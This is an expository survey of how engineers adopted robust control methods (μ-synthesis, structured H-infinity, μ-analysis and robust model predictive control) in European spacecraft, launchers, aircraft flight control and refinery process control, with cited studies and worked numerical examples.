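In some projects, engineers wanted accuracy more than faster design. ESA's *Robust Control Techniques for Large Satellites with Demanding Pointing Performances* applied μ-synthesis, which designs a controller for model errors of a known structure, to a system that steers a satellite's antennas. The pointing error fell from 0.05 to 0.027 degrees. A robust method can improve ordinary performance like this if the previous controller fell well short of what the hardware allowed.

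The labour savings came more slowly than Philippe's account might suggest. Pittet, Mignot and Viaud (2017), in *Attitude and active payload control*, recall that at first only control experts at the French space agency, CNES, could tune the weighting functions and the solver well enough to get a suitable controller. A company that wanted to depend less on skilled hand-tuners therefore had to employ other specialists to do this tuning.

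### Choosing the controller's form first

Pierre Apkarian and Dominikus Noll, two researchers in Toulouse, thought the main obstacle was the size of the controllers. They write in *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved* (2017) that the H-infinity theory of the 1980s "failed to take hold in practice" because engineers preferred simple controllers with a familiar layout. Ariane 5 and the telecommunications satellites are exceptions, but the Ariane team's complaint about size supports Apkarian and Noll's explanation.

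Their alternative, structured H-infinity control, lets the engineer fix the form of the controller in advance, so that only certain numbers remain to be chosen. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, reacts to an error, its accumulation and its rate of change, and their version has four such numbers. Their larger example is a power grid model with 90 states. A full-size controller for it would have 8,281 numbers to choose, while the one they designed, with eight states, had 81.

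The software can also tune one controller against several models at once. Apkarian and Noll, in *Optimization-Based Control Design Techniques and Tools*, write the problem as

minimise over x: the largest of the "soft" amplifications

subject to: every "hard" amplification ≤ 1

where x is the list of free numbers. Each amplification covers one path through one model, such as the path from wind to load with a heavy payload. Paths that nobody cares about can stay out of the problem, which removes the source of conservatism that had troubled the Ariane team.

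They demonstrate this on a model of an F-16 fighter with 27 adjustable parameters and nine cases, one normal and eight with failed control surfaces. The calculation took 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. On a combined measure of tracking error and control effort, where lower is better, the fault-tolerant controller scored 26 in this example, about 13 per cent worse than the 23 scored by a controller tuned only to the normal case.

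Fixing the controller's form makes the mathematics much harder. The full-size problem is essentially convex, but the fixed-form problem is not, and for many practical forms even deciding whether any stabilising controller exists is NP-complete. Apkarian and Noll therefore settled for a local optimum, which beats nearby controllers but perhaps not more distant ones.

Their choice weakens the claim that the controller is optimal, but it does not make the result less safe. Once the software has found a controller, it can calculate the worst amplification for every model on the list. That figure holds whether or not a better controller exists, though it does not cover models that are not on the list. If the search fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the requirements are impossible or the software started in the wrong place. The older full-size method settles that question.

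MATLAB, a program that most control engineers use, has included the first tool, hinfstruct, since 2010 and its more general successor, systune, since 2012. The best-known user was the team behind Rosetta, ESA's comet probe. In 2011, just before the probe entered a 31-month hibernation, engineers found that one thruster had lost 7.4 per cent of its efficiency, and the existing controller could not compensate. The on-board computer accepted controllers with at most eight states. Airbus designed new ones with hinfstruct in March 2014, and ESA uploaded them in May, six months before the lander reached the comet.

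*How We Saved the Rosetta Mission*, by Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz, argues that hinfstruct rescued the mission after Airbus and CNES had failed with their own software. Two of the three invented the tool. The paper also quotes a passage from *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites*, by Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues (2015), that describes a smaller role for hinfstruct in Airbus's daily work. According to the passage, hinfstruct supplies a good first guess, which Neptune, an older in-house program, refines to satisfy constraints that hinfstruct does not handle. Airbus used the combination for three Eurostar E3000 telecommunications satellites and for the Mercury probe BepiColombo.

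### The 2017 launcher benchmark

ArianeGroup and CNES tested the structured method on a benchmark, a simulated rocket that stands in for confidential Ariane data. It has more than 20 uncertain parameters and three possible payloads, of 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 kilograms. These are its main requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loop gain it must survive | 1 dB (about 11 per cent) | Listed worst cases |
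| Rise in loop gain it must survive | 3 dB (about 41 per cent) | Listed worst cases |
| Extra delay it must survive | 50 milliseconds | Listed worst cases |
| Peak of bending response, where the controller suppresses it | Below −6 dB | Listed worst cases |
| Air pressure times angle of attack | Below 150 kPa·degrees | Nominal rocket, four winds |
| Total nozzle movement | Below 200 degrees in 100 seconds | Nominal rocket, four winds |
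| Steady attitude error | At most 2 degrees | Nominal rocket |
| Nozzle angle and speed | At most 6 degrees and 15 degrees per second | Hardware limits |

The required gain margins are smaller than the usual 6 decibels, but they must remain even with the listed errors present. The worst cases lie on the edges of the uncertainty set, and the designer has to meet the stability limits in each of them, for every payload and at every moment of the flight. The load and nozzle limits apply only to the nominal rocket, so the benchmark requires worst-case stability but not worst-case performance.

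The structured controller reduced loads by 5 to 15 per cent, depending on the wind, and total nozzle movement by about 60 per cent, compared with an ordinary H-infinity controller that also met every requirement. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues acknowledge that the older design had a little room left for improvement, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new one's advantage.

Engineers design a controller for each of many moments in the flight and interpolate between them. Because the search finds a local optimum, it can land on a different one at each moment, which makes the gains jump and interpolation risky. The team began at the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure and worked outwards in both directions, starting each search from the controller found for the neighbouring moment and limiting how far the new one could differ from it. That worked on the benchmark, but they still listed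 repeatability as the one issue that needed attention from industry.

### VEGA keeps its classical controller

VEGA's controller has a few gains that act on attitude and sideways drift, plus filters that keep it from exciting the rocket's bending modes. *Advanced Robust Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle* (Navarro-Tapia, Simplício and colleagues, 2018), by researchers from Bristol and ESA, describes how engineers design it. They model the rocket at eleven moments from 10 to 110 seconds into the flight, and for each moment they design the gains and filters separately, then adjust them together. They schedule the results along the flight and test them heavily in a detailed simulator.

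All eleven VEGA flights up to the end of 2017 succeeded. The complaints about the control design process were mostly about labour. *Structured H-infinity and Linear Parameter Varying Control Design*, a 2017 paper by Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues with VEGA's maker, describes the process as expensive and slow, with tuning only partly automated and poorly connected from one mission to the next. The paper adds that classical margins allow for uncertainty only indirectly, and that nothing guarantees performance between the moments in flight chosen for the design.

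In a 2016 study, the team explained why industry had held back. H-infinity controllers were large for a flight computer, and engineers could not easily see what each part did. The weighting functions were also hard to relate to contract requirements. The team therefore expressed the weights in classical designers' terms, chiefly the speed and damping of the response. Using VEGA's own controller layout and a simplified model, they then tried structured H-infinity at two moments, and both times it reproduced the gains flown on the third mission.

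The exercise was useful because it gave VEGA's engineers a new procedure that began from a controller they already trusted. But reproducing a known answer does not make a rocket safer, and the researchers had chosen the weights with that answer in mind. NASA's engineers had similar worries about advanced control for the Space Launch System, a large rocket: complicated code, unpredictable responses, certification, and the difficulty of relating the analysis to gain and phase margins. They kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive element that adjusts its overall response.

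The Bristol team next tried to improve VEGA's controller by adding a model of wind to the design while keeping the same layout. In simulation with the wind recorded on VEGA's fifth flight, loads fell by about 33 per cent. In 1,000 further simulations with 125 parameters varied at random, the flown controller exceeded the load limit twice and the new one never did. The new controller's largest attitude errors were on average 10 to 13 per cent larger. A controller with no fixed layout and 13 states cut loads by about 40 per cent, which suggests that keeping VEGA's layout gave up some of the possible reduction.

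These simulations left out bending, which the flown controller had to allow for, and the new design had not gone through comparable verification. In work presented in 2018, the researchers included the first bending mode and uncertain parameters in the design itself. They still found choosing the weights tedious, and because the search was not deterministic, it was also hard to learn from the effect of changing a weight.

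Diz and colleagues are trying to reduce that tuning. In their 2026 method, the engineer first shapes the loop with familiar filters. An H-infinity calculation then maximizes the error the loop can tolerate in a standard mathematical description of the rocket. In a version they published earlier for a rigid rocket, the engineer sets three simple filters and two gains for the first flight point, and only two gains for each later point.

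On a model using VEGA's data, the new method and the usual H-infinity approach gave equivalent controllers for a rigid rocket. For a flexible rocket, designing the attitude controller and bending filter together took less work than designing them separately and gave similar results. So far the method has been tested in linear simulations at the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure, with sloshing and the rest of the flight left to later work.

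### Guarantee or saved time

Most of the reasons these engineers gave concern design time. Philippe mentions competitiveness and shorter development, VEGA's researchers wanted less tuning before each mission, and Diz and colleagues recommend their method partly because it gives similar results for less effort. ArianeGroup and CNES wanted better performance and lower development cost.

Saving time cannot fully explain why engineers replaced LQG with H-infinity control on Ariane 5, because LQG had already shortened the controller's design. Any controller had to meet stability margins before it could fly, whatever method produced it. H-infinity control let engineers design for those margins directly, whereas with LQG they had to check the margins afterwards and perhaps start again. VEGA's engineers met their margins by hand, which took more labour.

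In the 2017 VEGA study, worst-case mathematics helped the engineers find a good controller, and they used simulation to check whether it was good enough. A worst-case result of 1 or less would have meant that the controller met every demand in the weights. The eight designs scored between 1.7 and 2.7, which the engineers judged acceptable. This was reasonable, since some of the demands were far stricter than the official requirements. The target for sideways drift, for example, was 20 metres, while the rule allowed 500. The engineers had also designed each controller for the nominal rocket and left the uncertain parameters to the random simulations.

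In November 2020 a VEGA launch failed because, according to its operator Arianespace, workers had swapped the cables to the actuators that steer the upper stage's nozzle. The swap made the nozzle turn the wrong way, a fault that none of the uncertainty sets described here includes.

European engineers seldom had to give up much performance for robustness, because the new controllers usually replaced ones that computers had not fully optimised. Where they could see a loss of performance, they measured it. For example, ArianeGroup and CNES used the structured software to compare a controller with margins of 3 decibels and 20 degrees with one with margins of 2 decibels and 15 degrees, to find out how much the smaller margins would improve the angle of attack.

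## Aircraft flight control

Most aircraft with computerised controls fly on PID controllers. Engineers vary the gains with speed and altitude, a technique called gain scheduling, and add filters and switching logic. This is still the norm, according to *Commonalities between robust hybrid incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion and proportional-integral-derivative flight control* (Pollack, Theodoulis and van Kampen, 2024). Aircraft makers have strong reasons to fear the worst case, since people are on board and many fighters are deliberately unstable to improve their performance. Yet engineers have used worst-case mathematics more to tune and check these controllers than to replace them.

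One reason aircraft makers did not need to adopt worst-case robust methods is that they could already clear flight control laws without them. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) states that existing methods could handle "virtually any realistic design challenge", though the work was long and expensive. A new method therefore had to save effort, or give more reliable results for the same effort. In *Computational Challenges in Flight Control Design*, Varga hoped that better design tools could help cut the development cost of a new aircraft by up to 30 per cent. He also warned that the cost of designing and maintaining advanced controls could cancel out their savings in fuel and weight.

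### The GARTEUR design challenge

In October 1994, 22 European organisations accepted a design challenge from GARTEUR, the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe. The two problems were to land a large cargo aircraft automatically and to control a fighter that can fly with its nose at a steep angle to the airflow. People from the aircraft industry helped define both problems and evaluated the results. *Robust flight control. A design challenge* (1997), edited by Magni, Bennani and Terlouw, reports the results.

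The designs in *Robust flight control* used methods ranging from classical control to fuzzy logic. Of the twelve cargo designs, one used H-infinity control and two used μ-synthesis. Three of the six fighter designs used H-infinity control or μ-synthesis.

The designers of the cargo controllers had to allow for changes in mass and centre of gravity, and for an uncertain delay in the flight computer. Looye, Varga and colleagues (1998), in *Robustness Analysis Applied to Autopilot Design, Part 1*, then checked all twelve controllers with μ-analysis. For each one, they calculated a stability margin and found a combination of mass, balance and delay that would make the aircraft unstable, then validated the results with nonlinear simulations. Looye, Bennani and colleagues (1998) note in *Robustness Assessment of Flight Controllers for a Civil Aircraft using mu-Analysis* that the designs had come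 from nine methods, including root locus, a graphical technique from the 1940s. So a manufacturer could keep a classical controller and still use worst-case analysis to look for its weak points.

The hard part was building the model, which Looye and colleagues called "very demanding and time-consuming". μ-analysis needs a linear model with all the uncertain quantities separated into one block, and a quantity that appears many times in the equations takes up many places in that block. Varga's figures for the cargo aircraft show how large the block could become. With the speed fixed at 80 metres per second and only mass and two coordinates of the centre of gravity uncertain, it had 35 places, 17 of them for mass. When speed was uncertain too, the total rose to 193, even after simplification. Replacing mass with a coefficient that combines weight and speed reduced it to 90.

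That was for four uncertain quantities, and Varga estimated that an aircraft has about 20 in all. Each model was also accurate only near the flight condition it was built for. To cover every speed and altitude, engineers would need several models, and they could not tell in advance how many.

### Clearing a controller to fly

A second GARTEUR group worked from 1999 to 2002 on clearance, the stage before flight tests at which a manufacturer must prove to the authorities that a controller works correctly. Selier and colleagues put the main question as "In which region of the flight envelope is the aircraft safe to fly?" The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles to the airflow that the aircraft may use. At each point, engineers look for the worst combination of model errors, sensor errors and failures. For a fighter, they must also consider the many combinations of weapons and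 fuel tanks it can carry. If they find a problem that they can neither fix nor justify, they restrict the envelope.

The usual method in industry was to check a grid of cases, often the extreme values of each uncertain quantity. With 20 quantities, each at its lowest or highest value, a single flight condition has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Engineers can reduce the number by first finding out which quantities matter most, but they may still miss a failure that lies between the points of the grid. Consider a control loop whose stability depends on this equation:

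s³ + (3 + δ)s² + (3 + δ)s + (8.8 + 7δ) = 0

Here δ is one uncertain quantity that can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Over that range, the loop is stable when (3 + δ)² is greater than 8.8 + 7δ. This condition holds at the lowest value (4 against 1.8), the middle (9 against 8.8) and the highest (16 against 15.8). But the loop is unstable when δ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At δ = 0.5, for example, the figures are 12.25 and 12.3. Checking five evenly spaced values would reveal the instability. With 20 such quantities, however, a five-value grid has about 95 trillion points, which would take some 3,000 years to check at a thousand a second.

 

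μ-analysis can clear the whole range between the grid points in one test. The GARTEUR group compared it with four other new techniques and with industry's usual method, on a model of the fighter from the first challenge. Ten flight control specialists from industry then judged how widely each new technique applied, how conservative and reliable it was, and how much effort it took.

The specialists thought μ-analysis was potentially more reliable than checking a grid of points, but too conservative, because a loose upper bound on μ can lead to unnecessary flight restrictions. They recommended it for the end of the design stage or the start of clearance, and considered it "essential" to make the method less conservative before using it for clearance itself.

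Their main objection was that μ-analysis cannot readily check nonlinear behaviour over time. One GARTEUR test was whether the fighter would exceed an angle of 29 degrees to the airflow, or a load of seven times the force of gravity, when the pilot pulled the stick all the way back. A linear model predicts such a manoeuvre poorly, and it leaves out the top speed of the control surfaces. The elevator in Pollack and colleagues' model of a Boeing 747 can move at up to 37 degrees per second, so it cannot swing 10 degrees each way more than about 0.6 times a second. If it is commanded to swing faster, it lags behind. In August 1993 a Saab Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm after rapid stick movements had pushed its control surfaces to their speed limit.

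The specialists found optimisation-based search the most promising technique. The engineer writes a requirement as a distance from failure, and an algorithm varies the mass, balance and other quantities to minimise that distance. This works for any requirement that engineers can express mathematically, including the stick test, but the search is not guaranteed to find the worst case. The specialists still preferred it to a method whose guarantee covered only a linear model. That was sensible for engineers who needed to find faults, because they could replay each failure in a full simulation.

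Civil manufacturers had even less use for μ-analysis in clearance because they relied more on nonlinear tests than military manufacturers did. Later researchers tried to make the method more useful. Garulli, Masi and colleagues (2010) applied μ-analysis and related methods to models of a passenger aircraft that included bending and nonlinear behaviour. In *Flight Control Laws*, Roos, Döll and Biannic reduced the computation by solving the problem at a few frequencies and then quickly validating the result across the whole range. Their bounds are guaranteed but still conservative.

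### Fixed margins as a cheap worst-case method

The usual requirement of a 6-decibel gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin is itself a simple worst-case guarantee, with an uncertainty set of gain errors and extra lags. If the loop's gain falls to one at 5 radians per second, 45 degrees amounts to an extra delay of 0.16 seconds. Engineers don't have to work out where the error might come from, and they can read both margins from one plot of the loop's response.

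The rule also makes a coarse grid safer. In the example above, the loop passes at δ = 0 by only about 2 per cent, so an engineer who required a proper margin would have rejected it there without testing δ = 0.5. Industry combines the two methods, using the grid to cover errors that engineers can list and the margin at each point to allow for the rest.

Gain and phase can also change together, which the two separate margins do not cover. Clearance engineers therefore plot gain against phase and mark a zone around the point of instability that the curve must not enter. Selier and colleagues explain that the zone's boundaries come from practical experience rather than theory and are "not sacrosanct". If the curve enters the zone slightly and further investigation finds no danger, the aircraft may not need any restriction. Engineers therefore do not have to redesign a controller for every small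 violation.

The rule is weaker when several control surfaces act at once. Engineers test actuators one at a time and then several together, because a fall in hydraulic pressure could affect them all. But some combinations are easy to miss, such as the 10 per cent errors in opposite directions that destabilise the spinning satellite in Seiler, Packard and Gahinet's example. μ-analysis is designed to find such cases.

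Replacing the fixed margins with a single H-infinity limit can reduce performance more than the margins themselves do. If feedback never amplifies a disturbance by more than a factor of 2, the loop has margins of at least 6 decibels and 29 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees this way would require a limit of about 1.3, which would also let the gain rise more than fourfold before the loop could become unstable, although the rule requires only a doubling. By Bode's theorem, lowering the peak this far would weaken the suppression of disturbances at other frequencies.

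### H-infinity control in flight

Engineers have flown H-infinity controllers on aircraft. Between 1988 and 1993, researchers at Cambridge University developed one for a research Harrier, a jet that can hover by swivelling its engine nozzles. Hyde writes in *An H∞ loop-shaping design for the VAAC Harrier* that faster computers and numerically reliable solutions had by then made the method a practical alternative to classical design. In *Taking H control into flight*, Hyde and Glover (1993) describe a controller for the aircraft's longitudinal motion, which pilots tried in a simulator. The designers had to work out how to change the controller as the aircraft's speed changed and how to handle actuators reaching their limits.

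The flight tests succeeded. Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) concluded in *VSTOL first flight on an H-infinity control law* that the method could shorten design time and improve both robustness and performance in aircraft with several inputs and outputs. But few manufacturers had a theoretical research group close at hand, and Hyde later wrote in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier* that much of the success had depended on theoretical work going on alongside the project in the same Cambridge group.

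The Harrier was a two-seater, so a safety pilot could take over if the experimental controller performed badly. A safety pilot could also take over in the Bell 205 helicopter on which researchers from the University of Leicester tested H-infinity controllers with Canada's National Research Council, starting in the late 1990s. These flights showed that the method worked on real aircraft, but a manufacturer would still have had to certify it for ordinary service.

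FlightGlobal's *Experienced Harrier test pilot John Farley evaluates control concepts* describes how British researchers later used the Harrier to study a different problem, how pilots should control future jets that take off from short runways and land vertically. Test pilots from both teams competing to build the Joint Strike Fighter took part. The winning design became the F-35, whose controller uses another method, nonlinear dynamic inversion.

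### Dynamic inversion

Dynamic inversion uses a model of the aircraft to cancel the aircraft's natural behaviour. In simplified form, the nose accelerates up or down according to

dq/dt = aα + bδ

where q is the rate at which the nose pitches, α is its angle to the airflow, δ is now the elevator angle, and a and b depend on the aircraft and how it is flying. If the controller wants an acceleration ν, it solves the equation for the elevator angle:

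δ = (ν − aα)/b

With a perfect model, the nose accelerates at exactly ν, whatever the values of a and b. Engineers can then choose how the aircraft should feel to the pilot without considering its aerodynamics at the same time.

Pollack and colleagues consider this separation the method's main attraction. Engineers can see what each part of the controller does, which helps them verify it, and they can transfer the design between airframes. Being able to transfer the design suited the F-35, which has three versions, including one that lands vertically. In a PID controller, by contrast, the same few gains have to handle the requirements for handling, robustness and aerodynamics together.

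The method does not guarantee robustness. Suppose the model has a = 2 but the real value is 3. The controller cancels only two thirds of the effect, and the nose accelerates at ν + α, so the aircraft keeps some of its instability. An outer feedback loop has to handle the remaining instability, and engineers must check the result afterwards. F-35 engineers thus accepted weaker guarantees than H-infinity control offers in return for a design that was easier to understand and reuse.

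Incremental dynamic inversion relies less on the model. The controller measures the aircraft's current acceleration and calculates only the change in elevator angle needed to reach ν, so it no longer needs to know a. If the elevator is 20 per cent weaker than expected but responds at once, the first correction removes 80 per cent of the error, and after the second, 96 per cent is gone. Real elevators take time to move, and acceleration sensors are noisy and pick up the bending of the airframe. If the measurements of acceleration and elevator angle are out of step, the loop can become unstable. Hybrid versions therefore combine measurements with a model.

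Pollack and colleagues compared hybrid incremental inversion with conventional control on the Boeing 747 model. The model's tendency to pitch as its angle changes could be wrong by 50 per cent, and the strength of its elevator by 20 per cent. Every controller had to keep margins of 6 decibels and about 37 degrees despite these errors. The table gives the worst-case departure from the desired response. Lower is better, and the target is 1.

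| Controller | Cruise | Approach to landing |
|---|---|---|
| PI (PID without the derivative term) | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| PID | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Incremental inversion of pitch rate | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Incremental inversion of pitch rate and vertical acceleration combined | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The PID controller and the pitch-rate inversion did almost equally well because they are nearly the same controller. An incremental controller keeps adding corrections proportional to ν − dq/dt. Over time, these sum to one term proportional to the integral of ν and another proportional to q. If ν is proportional to the pitch-rate error, the result is a PI controller. Pollack and colleagues concluded that incremental inversion has no real advantage in robustness, and that its benefit is its clearer structure. The combined version did about 21 per cent better than PID on approach but 5 per cent worse in cruise, the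 only two conditions they tested.

Pollack and colleagues tuned all four designs with structured H-infinity software, so robust control played a part in each. They made good performance on the nominal aircraft a strict requirement, with an error limit 15 times tighter than the worst-case target, and then improved the worst case as far as that requirement allowed. They explained that this favours average flying quality over "remote worst-case scenarios".

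Certification gives manufacturers another reason to keep familiar controllers. In *Design and Simulator Evaluation of a Structured 2DoF H∞ Loop-Shaping Control Law*, Marques, Stroosma and Theodoulis (2025) designed a business jet controller using a method that reuses the structures certification procedures require. More novel designs are further from certification. In the European project RECONFIGURE, researchers used an Airbus flight simulator to test controllers meant to handle failures and extreme winds. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* calls the results very satisfactory for industry, but says there is "still a long way" from a design at that stage to one that is certified and flying.

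## Refineries and chemical plants

In 1992, when Eitelberg could not find a single use of QFT in process control, oil refineries were already installing another advanced method, model predictive control (MPC), in large numbers. MPC uses a model of the plant to plan future control moves, and it replans every minute or so. Nearly all industrial MPC uses nominal design. Researchers have published worst-case versions since 1987, but process plants have hardly used them.

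### Running close to the limits

Take a furnace that heats crude oil before distillation. About once a minute, its MPC controller goes through these steps:

1. It reads the temperatures, flows and valve positions.
2. It compares them with what the model predicted and corrects the prediction.
3. It calculates the most profitable steady conditions that the limits allow.
4. It finds the sequence of future moves, such as changes in fuel flow, that brings the furnace to those conditions at the lowest cost without breaking a limit.
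5. It makes the first move, discards the rest, and starts again a minute later.

Simple PID controllers underneath act every second to hold each flow and pressure at the value that the MPC controller sets.

A plant is usually most profitable when it runs at several limits at once, such as the highest temperature the furnace tubes can stand and the highest flow the pumps can deliver. LQG theory generally ignored such limits. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) gives this as one reason why LQG had little effect on the process industries. Another was the culture of the time, as most plant engineers had either never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

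Steadier control makes money mainly by letting operators set their target closer to a limit. If a temperature varies by up to 5 degrees, they have to aim 5 degrees below the limit. If MPC cuts the variation to 2 degrees, they can aim 3 degrees higher. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues, who described the first applications in 1976, made this argument and reported a gain of $150,000 a year from one refinery column. Shell had begun using its own version in 1973. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, thinks the energy crisis of that year was a major reason plants had to run near their limits. Camacho (2015), in *Robust MPC design, Future and Practical Applications*, calls economics the "real reason" for MPC's success and cites payback times of two to six months at the oil company Repsol.

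Qin and Badgwell surveyed vendors in 1999 and counted more than 4,600 installed MPC systems, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refineries had 67 per cent of those that the vendors classified by industry. The largest controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs. The count is rough, because each vendor decided what counted as one system and the survey left out systems that companies had built for themselves. By 2015, Camacho put the number at more than 30,000.

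The business case has not changed much. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* describes software that recalculates each unit's settings every minute, which lets the units run at maximum capacity.

All this happened with little help from theory. Nikolaou notes that successful applications came almost two decades before a rigorous proof that MPC with limits is stable. Practitioners told Qin and Badgwell that they did not see stability as a serious problem, and that they wanted to know when a model was good enough to stop testing the plant, or why a controller was performing badly. Their attitude makes sense for units that settle down by themselves, as many of the early products assumed the units would, but it would not have been acceptable in designing a rocket.

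### What vendors did about wrong models

Vendors guarded against model error mainly by measuring the plant thoroughly. In a typical test, engineers changed each input 8 to 15 times and recorded the response, working around the clock for 5 to 15 days. They had no tool for determining when they had enough data, so they generally tested for longer than necessary.

The controller also corrected its model while running. Suppose the furnace follows this equation from one minute to the next:

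x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5u + w

Here x is the temperature in degrees above some reference, x⁺ is its value a minute later, u is the change in fuel flow from its normal value, and w is any effect the model leaves out. If the fuel becomes richer and adds a degree every minute, the temperature will drift up by 10 degrees unless something corrects it. Most products in the survey subtracted the predicted temperature from the measured one and added the difference, or bias, to all future predictions. If the controller then tries to remove the whole predicted error in the next minute, the furnace is 1 degree too hot at first, 0.9 degrees a minute later, and still about a third of a degree after ten minutes. This method is simple and eventually removes a steady error, but it corrects disturbances like this one slowly. Only two of the products used a Kalman filter, which can correct them faster.

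Engineers also made the controller less aggressive. The simplest way was to penalize large moves in its objective function, which slows the response and makes it less sensitive to model error. They chose the penalty largely by trial and error, then simulated the plant with altered models to see whether the controller still worked. Qin and Badgwell warn that even thorough simulation cannot cover every scenario, and that the trade-off between performance and robustness "is generally not very clear".

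Most products also treated limits on outputs as soft, meaning that the optimiser could exceed them but incurred a penalty for doing so. If every limit were hard, a large disturbance could leave the optimiser with no permitted plan.

Several vendors' software estimated how wrong a model might be, but only Honeywell's controller, RMPCT, used the estimate in its design. The engineer entered the likely model errors, and the software chose the tuning that performed best under the worst of them. Customers bought this worst-case design, but the software did the worst-case calculation in advance to set the tuning and did not have to repeat it every minute.

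Other vendors were slow to follow. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, write that almost every MPC package by then estimated model uncertainty, but the control algorithms made no explicit use of it. Forbes worked at Honeywell, so they probably meant the algorithms that run every minute, not the tuning tool. An engineer who doubted a model could make the controller more sluggish or discard the model. They conclude that robust MPC theory "remains largely unavailable to the practitioner".

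### Planning for every disturbance

Robust MPC puts the uncertainty set inside the planning problem. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, sets out the ordinary and worst-case problems, which compare as follows:

| | Ordinary MPC | Min-max robust MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Model | xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ), with any wᵢ in a set W |
| What the optimiser chooses | A sequence of moves u₀, u₁, … | A sequence of rules π₀, π₁, …, with uᵢ = πᵢ(xᵢ) |
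| Cost to minimise | Σ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + V(x_N) | The largest value of Σ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + V(x_N) over all disturbances |
| Where the limits must hold | On the one predicted path | On every possible path |

The function ℓ is the cost of each minute, N is the number of minutes in the plan, and V is the cost assigned to the plant's state at the end of the plan.

The optimiser has to choose rules, which control engineers call policies, because a fixed sequence of moves doesn't use later measurements. Suppose w can be anywhere between −1 and 1 degree each minute. If the furnace followed a fixed sequence for ten minutes, the errors could add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 6.5 degrees, and the plan would have to be that far below the limit by the tenth minute. But the controller would have measured the temperature ten times by then and cut the fuel. With a rule that cuts u by 0.8 for every degree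 above the plan, the error could never exceed 2 degrees.

The difference is much larger for a plant that is unstable without control. If the 0.9 in the equation were 1.2, as it might be for a reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction, the error under a fixed sequence could reach 26 degrees in ten minutes. There might then be no fixed sequence that satisfied the limits, even though a simple feedback rule could easily control the reactor.

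Researchers cannot search all possible rules, so they search only simple families of rules. The calculation can still be enormous. A disturbance that takes either its highest or lowest value in each of ten minutes has 1,024 possible histories, and five such disturbances together have about a quadrillion. Camacho dates min-max MPC with fixed sequences to 1987 and the version with rules to 1997 and 1998. As of 2015, he knew of no application of the version with rules to a real process.

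### What a tighter limit costs

Tube MPC avoids most of this calculation by fixing the feedback rule in advance. Mayne (2019), in a later talk also called *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, gives the rule for linear plants:

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

The optimiser plans a path x̄ and moves ū for an undisturbed plant, and the feedback K pulls the real plant back towards that path. For the furnace, the error e = x − x̄ follows

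e⁺ = (0.9 + 0.5K)e + w

With K = −0.8, this is e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If w stays at 1, the error grows to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, but never exceeds 2. The real temperature therefore stays within 2 degrees of the plan, in a band that researchers call a tube. Engineers calculate the tube's width beforehand and tighten the limits by that amount. If the furnace must stay below 10 degrees on this scale, the plan must stay below 8. The controller then solves an ordinary MPC problem with the tighter limits. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) calls tube MPC "a practical alternative" to the full worst-case search.

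The refinery pays for the 2-degree margin every hour, whether or not a disturbance comes. If each degree is worth $20 an hour in extra product, the margin costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. The plan must also leave some fuel adjustment unused so that the feedback can respond to disturbances.

| Feedback K | Temperature margin (degrees) | Fuel adjustment held back each way | How many times stronger than modelled the fuel can be before the loop is unstable |
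|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 | 0 | Any |
| −0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.75 |
| −1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Stronger feedback halves the temperature margin, but the loop then tolerates much less error in the estimate of how fuel affects temperature. No feedback controller can reduce the margin below 1 degree, because each disturbance affects the temperature before the controller can respond.

A plant could save money by accepting occasional violations. Suppose w is random and independent from one minute to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. With K = −0.8, a margin of about 0.8 degrees would keep the furnace within its limit 99 per cent of the time. The refinery would save about $210,000 a year compared with the full margin, and the furnace would be slightly too hot for around 14 minutes a day. That might be acceptable for a limit that protects the life of the tubes. But the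 calculation fails if disturbances persist, as they would if the fuel stayed rich all afternoon.

### Too complex for the people who run it

Mayne helped develop this theory, but by 2015 he doubted that much of it would suit the process industries. He considered a modest plant with 150 states and 50 inputs. A method that samples a few thousand possible disturbances would give its optimiser about 100,000 constraints at every step. Ordinary MPC for the same plant already had to limit its plans to ten steps or fewer. For nonlinear plants, choosing a rule for every future step seemed to him harder than designing one good controller in advance, and MPC was meant to avoid the need for that design.

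His other objection was that the people who maintain a refinery unit's controller need to understand what it is doing, and they are usually not control experts. A carmaker can pay experts to perfect one controller and then sell it in thousands of cars, whereas every refinery unit is different. Faster computers have weakened his objection about size since 2015, but not this one.

Forbes and colleagues report that operators who do not understand a controller's moves may switch it off, sometimes for the rest of the shift. In their example, a paper machine has two moisture readings to control and two steam pressures to adjust. When one pressure reaches its limit, the MPC controller lets the first moisture reading drift off target because this brings the second closer to its target. The move is correct, but it can look like a mistake to an operator who is used to having a separate loop for each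 reading. A worst-case controller would probably puzzle operators more often, since it would also act cautiously to guard against disturbances that never came.

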